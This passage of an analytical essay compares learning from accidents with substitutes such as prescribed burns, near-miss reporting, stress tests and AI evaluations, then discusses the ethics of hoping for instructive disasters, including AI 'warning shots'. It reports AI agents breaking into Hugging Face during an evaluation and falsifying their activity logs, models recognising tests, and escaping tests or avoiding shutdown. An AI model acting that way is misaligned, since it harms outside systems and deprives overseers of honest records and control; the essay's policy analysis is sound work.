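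The benefit more than halved when the wildfire came more than ten years after the treatment, so crews have to repeat it. A district with 100,000 hectares of dry forest would need to burn 10,000 a year to treat all of it once a decade. If it burns only 2,000 a year, it treats a fifth of the forest in ten years. A 65% cut in severity on that fifth lowers the average for the whole forest by 13%, not counting any remaining benefit from older burns.

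Prescribed fires can also escape. On the morning of 6 April 2022, a Forest Service crew lit a test fire in the Santa Fe National Forest in New Mexico. They judged it successful at 12:34 and continued the burn. About four hours later, managers declared it a wildfire, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022). It became known as the Hermits Peak Fire. Another crew had burned piles of wood nearby in January, and these smouldered through several snowstorms before flaring up in April as the Calf Canyon Fire. The two fires merged into the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history, which burned more than 530 square miles (about 137,000 hectares), destroyed over 900 structures and led to evacuation orders for more than 27,000 people, according to *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*.

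The crew at Hermits Peak had mostly followed its plan. Wildfire Today's *Report released for the prescribed fire* says that the fuel was drier than they realised, and that preparing the fireline had left more heavy wood on the ground. The Forest Service's review also blamed a backlog. According to Henderson and Nilsen's *US Forest Service admits errors in routine prescribed burn*, a government shutdown, the pandemic and a court order protecting an owl had delayed earlier burns, which created urgency to get this one done. The Service then halted prescribed burning nationwide for 90 days, which can only have made the backlog worse.

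Prescribed fires rarely escape. ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas* cites a federal count of 43 escapes in about 50,000 projects between 2012 and 2021, or roughly one in 1,200. But the count stops just before the Hermits Peak fire, and the number of escapes is a poor measure of damage because a single escape can destroy 900 structures. Spread over 50,000 projects, that loss is about one structure per 55 projects. Prescribed burning near towns could easily save more than that, though the figures on severity do not show whether it does.

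### Near misses, drills and deliberate faults

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

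The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes. Few wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

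Protecting people from punishment can lead them to report far more. After Denmark gave air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This increase reflects greater candour and doesn't show whether flying became safer. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved too, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

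Bank stress tests can reveal weak banks before a recession does. In early 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and found that ten were short of capital by about $75 billion in total. They published the results and gave the ten until November to raise it. Nine did, and the tenth needed more government money. The government had promised in advance to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it, which probably reassured investors as much as the test did.

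Like foresters who set prescribed fires, software engineers sometimes cause small but real failures at a time and place they choose, a practice called *chaos engineering*. Netflix wrote a program that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Over one weekend in September 2014, Amazon, which rents servers to Netflix, had to restart many of them at short notice. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those never came back, but its software replaced them and customers had no interruption. Without a comparison company that had skipped the practice, we can't tell how much it helped, but Netflix's system could clearly cope with losing a single server.

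Simulators replace the practice that operators lose when automation handles the routine problems. The best evidence comes from surgery, where researchers can run randomised trials. In 2002 Neal Seymour and colleagues trained eight of 16 surgical residents on a virtual-reality simulator, then watched all 16 remove part of a real gallbladder from the liver. Those trained on the simulator averaged 1.2 errors per operation, and the others averaged 7.4. The trial was small and tested a routine skill, so it is weaker evidence about emergencies.

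### Testing AI systems

AI developers rely mainly on evaluations. A *capability evaluation* measures what a system can do if it tries. For instance, testers might ask it to break into a practice network. Developers often remove safeguards for these tests, as OpenAI did for its hacking test. A *safety evaluation* measures what the system tends to do. Testers might give it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then count how often it does so.

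Evaluations can change a developer's decisions without an accident. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give substantial help to people trying to make biological or similar weapons. It is much harder to say how many accidents evaluations have prevented, or how well a good result predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluations can also cause accidents themselves, as prescribed fires do when they escape. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a capability evaluation.

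### Laws on reporting AI incidents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested a registry of AI incidents like those in aviation. California passed a reporting law, SB 53, that September, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

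- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

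A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack by an AI acting without human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
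| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 |

The RAISE Act has no record yet, although New York opened registration for developers in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

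SB 53's first serious test, in the summer of 2026, did not produce a report. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which sounds close to the law's category of deception, but that category also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

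A pilot who descends too early but misses the mountain can file a report. Under three of the four categories in these laws, an AI developer has nothing to report until there is actual harm, so most of the law records accidents rather than providing warnings before they happen.

Europe's rules did somewhat better. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but the rules do not require an independent investigation, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that the public learned about the recent incidents from companies, outside researchers and government evaluators. It concludes that current laws do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or learns from them.

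*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma for lawmakers, who may choose bad rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. The law was meant to generate the evidence they needed, but much of the pressure to improve it came from accidents. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

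### What tests and reports miss

A test covers only what its designers thought of. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, but Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from rising ones. The bank was not yet due to take the test, but it might well have passed. Drills have the same weakness. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as they had practised it, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise.

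People and machines may also behave better during a test if they can recognise it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on only when they detected an emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI systems can recognise tests without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance. A model that can tell the difference may still behave the same way in both, but testers can no longer assume that it does.

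Reporting depends on trust. Confidentiality builds that trust, but it also weakens the pressure on companies to act. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. California's yearly summary will be anonymised, so, as Johnson (2025) points out, the public will not learn which models were involved. That is sensible if the aim is to get companies to admit mistakes, but it also means a company could report a serious near miss without losing customers.

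Drills seldom frighten people into spending money. In July 2004, Louisiana officials spent a week working through an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans and left huge numbers of people stranded. Federal managers then postponed much of the follow-up work for lack of funds. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise, which had given planners a remarkably good warning but created little pressure to act on it.

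### When a substitute is good enough

A substitute can be imperfect and still defeat the case for tolerating accidents. In the earlier break-even condition, suppression prevented *n* small accidents costing *s* each, and raised the yearly probability of a large one, costing *L*, by Δ*p*. Suppose a substitute removes a fraction *f* of that added probability but does harm *c* each year, for example through escaped burns. Suppression with the substitute is then better than tolerating the accidents if

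(1 − *f*) × Δ*p* × *L* + *c* < *n* × *s*.

If small accidents do 10 units of harm a year, and suppressing them raises the yearly chance of a 2,000-unit loss by 1 percentage point, suppression alone prevents 10 units of harm a year but adds an expected 20. With a substitute source of warnings that does 2 units of harm a year, suppression becomes worthwhile once *f*, the share of the added risk that the substitute removes, exceeds 60%.

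How well a substitute for small accidents works in practice depends partly on how much of the system it covers. Prescribed fire works well where crews burn, but the Forest Service burns too little land. A substitute for warnings has to cover near misses and include a search for failures that nobody has planned for. Netflix's random shutdowns do some of this, but a program that only switches off servers will not find a corrupted database.

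Someone must also be required to act on the result. The 2009 stress test worked partly because regulators had decided beforehand what a bank would have to do if it fell short, and by when. Such a rule can replace much of the pressure that a failure would have created. The hurricane exercise had no such rule, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to stop anything after reporting an incident. California's proposed shutdown power would help fill that gap if the legislature adopts it and officials are willing to use it.

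The fair comparison for a test is an accident as people actually respond to it, which is often badly. BP's managers had decades of fatal accidents at Texas City to learn from, and still had not fixed what was wrong when the refinery exploded. A test that managers ignore is no less effective than those accidents were, and it gives the warning without killing anyone.

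## The ethics of hoping for or allowing an instructive disaster

Sometimes a disaster brings reforms that years of warnings did not. Five years after the Texas City explosion, the American oil industry's trade body published standard measures of process safety, which refineries had lacked for decades. Cases like this lead some people to think that a disaster can be worth the harm it causes. They may mean several different things by that, some much worse than others.

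Suppose an official learns of a gas leak at a chemical plant. Unless someone closes a valve, ten people who live nearby will die tonight. She can have it closed. But hundreds of other plants use the same kind of valve, and she expects that ten deaths would shock the legislature into passing rules that save a thousand people over the coming decades. She could take any of four stances:

- *judging* that the deaths would do more good than harm;
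- *hoping* that the leak kills people, for the sake of the rules;
- *allowing* the deaths, by leaving the valve open;
- *causing* them, by opening a valve that was shut.

Judging that a disaster prevented worse ones does not commit a person to hoping for a disaster or allowing one. An essay in the *European Review of Books* argues that without Chernobyl, the Soviet Union might have kept installing the same unsafe type of reactor, and a similar catastrophe would have happened somewhere else. The essay may be wrong, but a reader can accept its claim without being glad that Chernobyl happened.

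### The case for leaving the valve open

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. If the official is sure of her forecast, leaving the valve open saves 990 lives on balance. Even if she is unsure, they would accept the ten deaths if leaving the valve open raises the chance of the rules by more than one percentage point, because a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves ten on average.

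She could instead close the valve and publish what nearly happened. A consequentialist would accept this only if the near miss were at most one percentage point less likely than the ten deaths to bring about the rules, which would save 1,000 people. If the deaths would bring them about 60% of the time and the near miss 30%, leaving the valve open would save an expected 590 people after subtracting the ten deaths, while closing it would save 300.

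The case for allowing a small disaster seems overwhelming when the large one is human extinction. The table shows how much a small disaster would have to reduce the probability of a large one to prevent as much expected harm as it causes.

| Lives lost in the large disaster | Reduction that justifies ten deaths | Reduction that justifies a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | None |
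| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10¹⁶ (everyone who might ever live) | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rough estimate of how many people could still live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. With that many lives at stake, almost any small disaster looks worth allowing, because nobody can rule out that it would lower the risk of extinction by one part in ten billion.

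As with suppression in general, though, the size of the loss does not show whether a small disaster would raise or lower the risk. A disaster can start a panic, discredit careful regulators or give one government a reason to race another. By the same arithmetic, an official who guessed that a small disaster would raise the risk would have reason to do almost anything to prevent it.

Consequentialists also have reason to distrust officials who make this calculation, especially those who have wanted the rules for years. Suppose officials in 100 countries each face such a leak, and each believes that ten deaths would have a 5% chance of bringing in rules that save 1,000 people. Each then expects to save 50 people by letting ten die. If the real chance is 0.5% and they all leave the leak alone, a thousand people die and the rules save about 500. Fewer people would have died if the officials had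 always closed the valve.

That is a good practical argument, but it gives an official whose forecast is accurate no reason to close the valve.

### What the ten people could object

The neighbours could complain that the official is using them. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) imagined doctors who leave the hard-to-cure cases of a new disease untreated in order to study it, expecting to save more people later. He compared them with doctors who leave such patients untreated because medicine is scarce and others are easier to cure. Both groups only withhold treatment, and the same number of people die. But the doctors studying the disease need their untreated patients, while the doctors short of medicine would manage just as well if those patients did not exist. The official likewise needs her ten neighbours, because her plan would fail if they were all away for the night.

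The US Public Health Service did something close to this in Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972 it followed about 400 black men with syphilis to see how the disease progressed. It deceived them about what it was doing and kept them from treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure.

The official also has a duty to rescue the ten, because they are particular people in danger now and protecting them is her job. Nobody can yet name the thousand, and each of them had only a small chance of dying. If the rules save a thousand people out of ten million, they cut each person's risk by one in 10,000, whereas the open valve kills all ten. Some philosophers compare each person's complaint separately and think the ten clearly have the stronger ones. Others reply that a thousand particular people will die without the rules, and that their lives are worth no less because nobody knows who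 they are. The second group is right about the value of the lives, but that doesn't release the official from a duty she took on, just as a lifeguard may not let a swimmer drown even if the publicity would pay for more lifeguards.

Nobody asked the ten for their consent. The official might say that they would have agreed beforehand, but people who live beside a chemical plant have less reason to agree than those who live across town. A policy that kills ten people and saves a thousand lowers everyone's risk of dying if nobody knows where the leak will be, and people usually know where the plants are. She could not put the policy to a vote either. If people knew that officials sometimes let leaks kill, they would blame the next disaster on the officials, and the legislature would regulate officials instead of valves. The policy therefore has to stay secret to succeed, and Immanuel Kant thought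 that any such policy is unjust if it affects other people's rights.

The lesson is uncertain as well. The legislature might blame the operator on duty, or ban the gas and drive the plant to use something worse.

Finally, the secret may come out. When the Tuskegee study became public in 1972, Congress responded with a law to protect people in medical research, so in that sense the scandal was instructive. But the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that the news also led older black men to avoid doctors, and cut black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. The true figure may well be smaller, because isolating one cause of a change in life expectancy is hard. Even a much smaller effect would mean the distrust harmed far more men than the study had.

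### Doing, allowing and intending

Two principles that philosophers often use to limit consequentialism lead to different conclusions here. According to the *doing/allowing distinction*, causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, harming people as a goal, or as a means to one, is harder to justify than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The table adds two variations on the leak to show how these conclusions differ.

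| What the official does | Doing or allowing? | Means or side effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valve open so that ten deaths will bring the rules | Allowing | Means |
| Sends her only repair crew to another leak, which threatens a thousand people, while ten die here | Allowing | Side effect |
| Opens the valve so that ten deaths will bring the rules | Doing | Means |
| Diverts a gas cloud from a town of a thousand people to a street of ten | Doing | Side effect |

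Both principles count against opening the valve, and neither counts against sending the crew where it will save more people. They differ on the other two cases. Diverting the gas is easier to justify under double effect, because the deaths in the street contribute nothing to saving the town, but harder under the doing/allowing distinction, because the official sends the gas there herself.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives the ten neighbours little protection. The official allows ten deaths if she leaves the valve open, but she arguably allows a thousand if she closes it and the rules never pass. Since both would be failures to save people, the distinction gives her no reason to ignore the numbers. The doctrine of double effect does count against leaving the valve open, because her plan works only if the gas reaches people.

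Critics have attacked both principles. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight in itself. In his example, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man goes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. This suggests that an official who wants the deaths for a purpose can't excuse herself by saying that she only allowed them, though it doesn't prove that the difference never matters.

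The official could respond to the doctrine of double effect by saying that she never intended anyone to die. She wanted only the outrage, and would have been delighted if people had wrongly believed that ten of their neighbours were dead. Quinn's answer to such excuses is that her plan requires the gas to reach those people, and she knows that it will kill them. In his view that is enough for the doctrine to count against her, whether or not she strictly intends their deaths.

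Both principles concern how people act, so neither applies directly to judging or hoping. But someone who thinks it is wrong to aim at a death will probably be uneasy about wishing for one.

### Whether hope alone can be wrong

Suppose the official hears about the leak too late to do anything, and catches herself hoping that it has killed enough people to make the news. Because her hope changes nothing, it cannot be wrong if only results matter.

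In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), the philosopher Thomas Hurka treats virtue as wanting and enjoying what is good and hating what is bad, each roughly in proportion to how good or bad it is. On this view, enjoying another person's pain is a fault even if nobody ever finds out.

By this standard, we should judge the official by how she feels about the ten. She wants their deaths only so that a thousand people will live, and that aim is good. If she learned that the gas had missed everyone and the legislature was passing the rules anyway, she should be relieved. She would be at fault if she felt slightly cheated. She would also be at fault if she thought so much about the thousand that she felt nothing for the ten, because being useful does not make their deaths less bad.

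Preferring the smaller of two disasters is different from wishing for one. If either ten people or a thousand are certain to die, anyone who cares about them should prefer ten. But an official who wishes for the leak is comparing it with a night on which nobody dies. She may be right that the quiet night would lead to a thousand deaths later, but her wish depends on that forecast, so she should hold it no more firmly than the forecast deserves.

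Hoping for an instructive disaster may not stay harmless for long when the person hoping has responsibilities. An official who has come to want a leak may respond a little more slowly to the next report of one.

### Whether catastrophes teach

Critics of industrial society argued about instructive disasters well before the current debate about AI. In 1977 the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont said he sensed a series of catastrophes coming. He would call them "pédagogiques" if they were large enough to wake the world but not to crush everything, and he thought nothing else could overcome people's inertia. *Régions, écologie*, a chapter on his later work, quotes the passage and calls it a "pedagogy of catastrophes".

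The French economist Serge Latouche adopted that phrase in a 1998 lecture. *La société moderne face au défi technologique* (Latouche, 1998) calls breakdowns and technological accidents misfortunes that people can only deplore, but also chances for them to notice what is wrong and refuse to go on. Both writers judge that disasters can do good, but neither proposes allowing one. Latouche later became more pessimistic. In the interview *Serge Latouche : « La décroissance vise le travailler moins pour travailler mieux »* (Cazenave and Charrel, 2018), he says that only a shock can now bring people to their senses. This makes disasters sound necessary as well as useful, but his example is the French revolt of May 1968, which was not a disaster.

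He gave a better example in 1998, the London smog of December 1952, which killed some 4,000 Londoners in five days and led Parliament to pass the Clean Air Act in 1956. Even so, the law took more than three years to pass, and fogs in 1880 and 1892 had each killed perhaps a thousand people without comparable effect.

Latouche's idea is quite different from the "heuristics of fear" of the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, though Latouche thinks the two are close. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argues that people have a duty to imagine the harm that a technology could do to future generations, and to let themselves fear it. When the stakes are high enough, they should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. The purpose is to prevent the disaster, and the method can work without anyone dying. Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards if the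 disaster never came.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy also tries to learn from disasters that have not happened. He thinks the main obstacle is that people do not believe what they know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened catastrophism", 2002), he advises them to treat a future catastrophe as already fixed, so that it seems real enough to make them act. But if they prevent the catastrophe, it was never fixed. Dupuy answers, roughly, that they should never regard it as fully averted, because an accident could still bring it about. He has also said that "hope must be proscribed", according to Grandazzi's *Commemorating the Chernobyl disaster* (2006). He meant the hope that technology will get people out of trouble, not the hope for a useful disaster.

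The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk doubted that even real disasters teach people much. In passages from his *Eurotaoismus* (1989) that Grandazzi quotes, he predicts that major accidents will not make people question the direction or speed of modern civilisation, because "consciousness is tougher than facts". In his view, someone who ignored advice while there was time will also refuse to learn from experience. If Chernobyl failed to change people's minds, someone who believes in instructive disasters will conclude that it was not bad enough and that something worse has to happen, and Sloterdijk asks "up to what point?" By the same reasoning, if ten deaths bring no rules, the official has grounds to wait for a leak that kills a hundred.

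Sloterdijk was too pessimistic about reactors. Within months of Chernobyl, governments had agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and Soviet engineers altered the remaining reactors of the same type. But the accident taught less than these changes suggest, because it created pressure to fix a fault that the designers already knew about. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of this type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, had found that lowering the control rods could briefly raise its power. The designers had not corrected the fault, and it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl three years later.

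Sloterdijk has a stronger case about industrial society as a whole, which was his real subject. Grandazzi points out that the mathematician John von Neumann had said something similar in 1955. Von Neumann thought that people would ban dangerous technologies only if the disasters they feared had already happened, and that not even the recent wars had disillusioned them enough.

### Hoping for AI warning shots

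Some people who worry about AI hope for a *warning shot*, a harmful event that raises concern about a much larger danger of the same kind. They think that governments will not restrain AI until it has killed many people, and that it would be better for this to happen while AI is still too weak to kill everyone.

The best-known statement of this view is second-hand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* that the head of an AI company had privately told him "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. He did not name the executive. NDTV introduces the interview as if Russell himself thought that only such a disaster could move world leaders, but in the quoted remarks he attributes the view to the executive.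 Russell himself urged governments to decide now what level of risk is acceptable. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives.

Taken literally, the executive was preferring the smaller of two disasters, which is correct if the alternative really is extinction. But an AI company might cause the disaster itself, so its head is more like the owner of the chemical plant than a bystander who hears about the leak too late. According to Russell, leading AI executives say in private that they wish they could stop, but only Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said so in public. An executive who cannot stop alone can at least repeat in public what he or she told Russell, which might give some of the same warning as a disaster without killing anyone.

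Predicting a disaster is different from hoping for one. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, warned in November 2026 that it was only a matter of time before AI caused its own Chernobyl. Hinton could believe this without expecting any good to come of it.

Others in AI safety find the hope callous, because they say people trying to prevent disasters should not look forward to the benefits of failing. They also think people who hold it misjudge how the public would respond. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that runs the equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to spare them suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many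 people have settled on a different explanation or lost interest. In the campaigner's view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Someone has to teach them this beforehand, so the disaster saves much less effort than it seems to.

One reader replied that people could hope for "windows of opportunity" instead of disasters. This avoids most of the moral objection, because a window need not involve harm. For example, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made many people take AI risk seriously without an accident.

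Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. People might then draw a lesson that applies only to weak systems. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

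Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of societies that learned little, or the wrong thing, from a disaster. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end research that makes viruses deadlier, yet most such research was continuing in August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares find this somewhat encouraging, since prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But AI companies can prepare too, and they have more money. If the best-organised group decides what lesson is drawn from a disaster, people who hope for one are taking a considerable risk with other people's lives.

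Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the response to earlier misbehaviour by AI systems as "a collective shrug". That was fair in 2025 but is less fair now. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but OpenAI and Congress still reacted to it, which is evidence against the idea that only mass death gets attention.

Deaths may not even be the most persuasive evidence. In a forecasting study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, people who were sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. They would raise this to only 0.25% after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1% if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Some sceptics may have raised their estimate less after the deaths because they assumed that governments would react strongly and so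 reduce the remaining danger.

Hardly anyone who hopes for a warning shot proposes to allow one, but people can slip from hoping to allowing. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system and keeps quiet, expecting a useful scandal, is allowing the harm. So is anyone who withholds a safety measure so that AI will fail while it is still weak, as the argument about the climber and the chalk recommends. The neighbours' objections apply to both people, and neither can be nearly as confident as the official was about what the deaths would achieve.

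People can prepare to make use of a disaster while doing everything they can to prevent it. The official can close the valve tonight, publish an account of what nearly happened, and draft rules in case another plant leaks.
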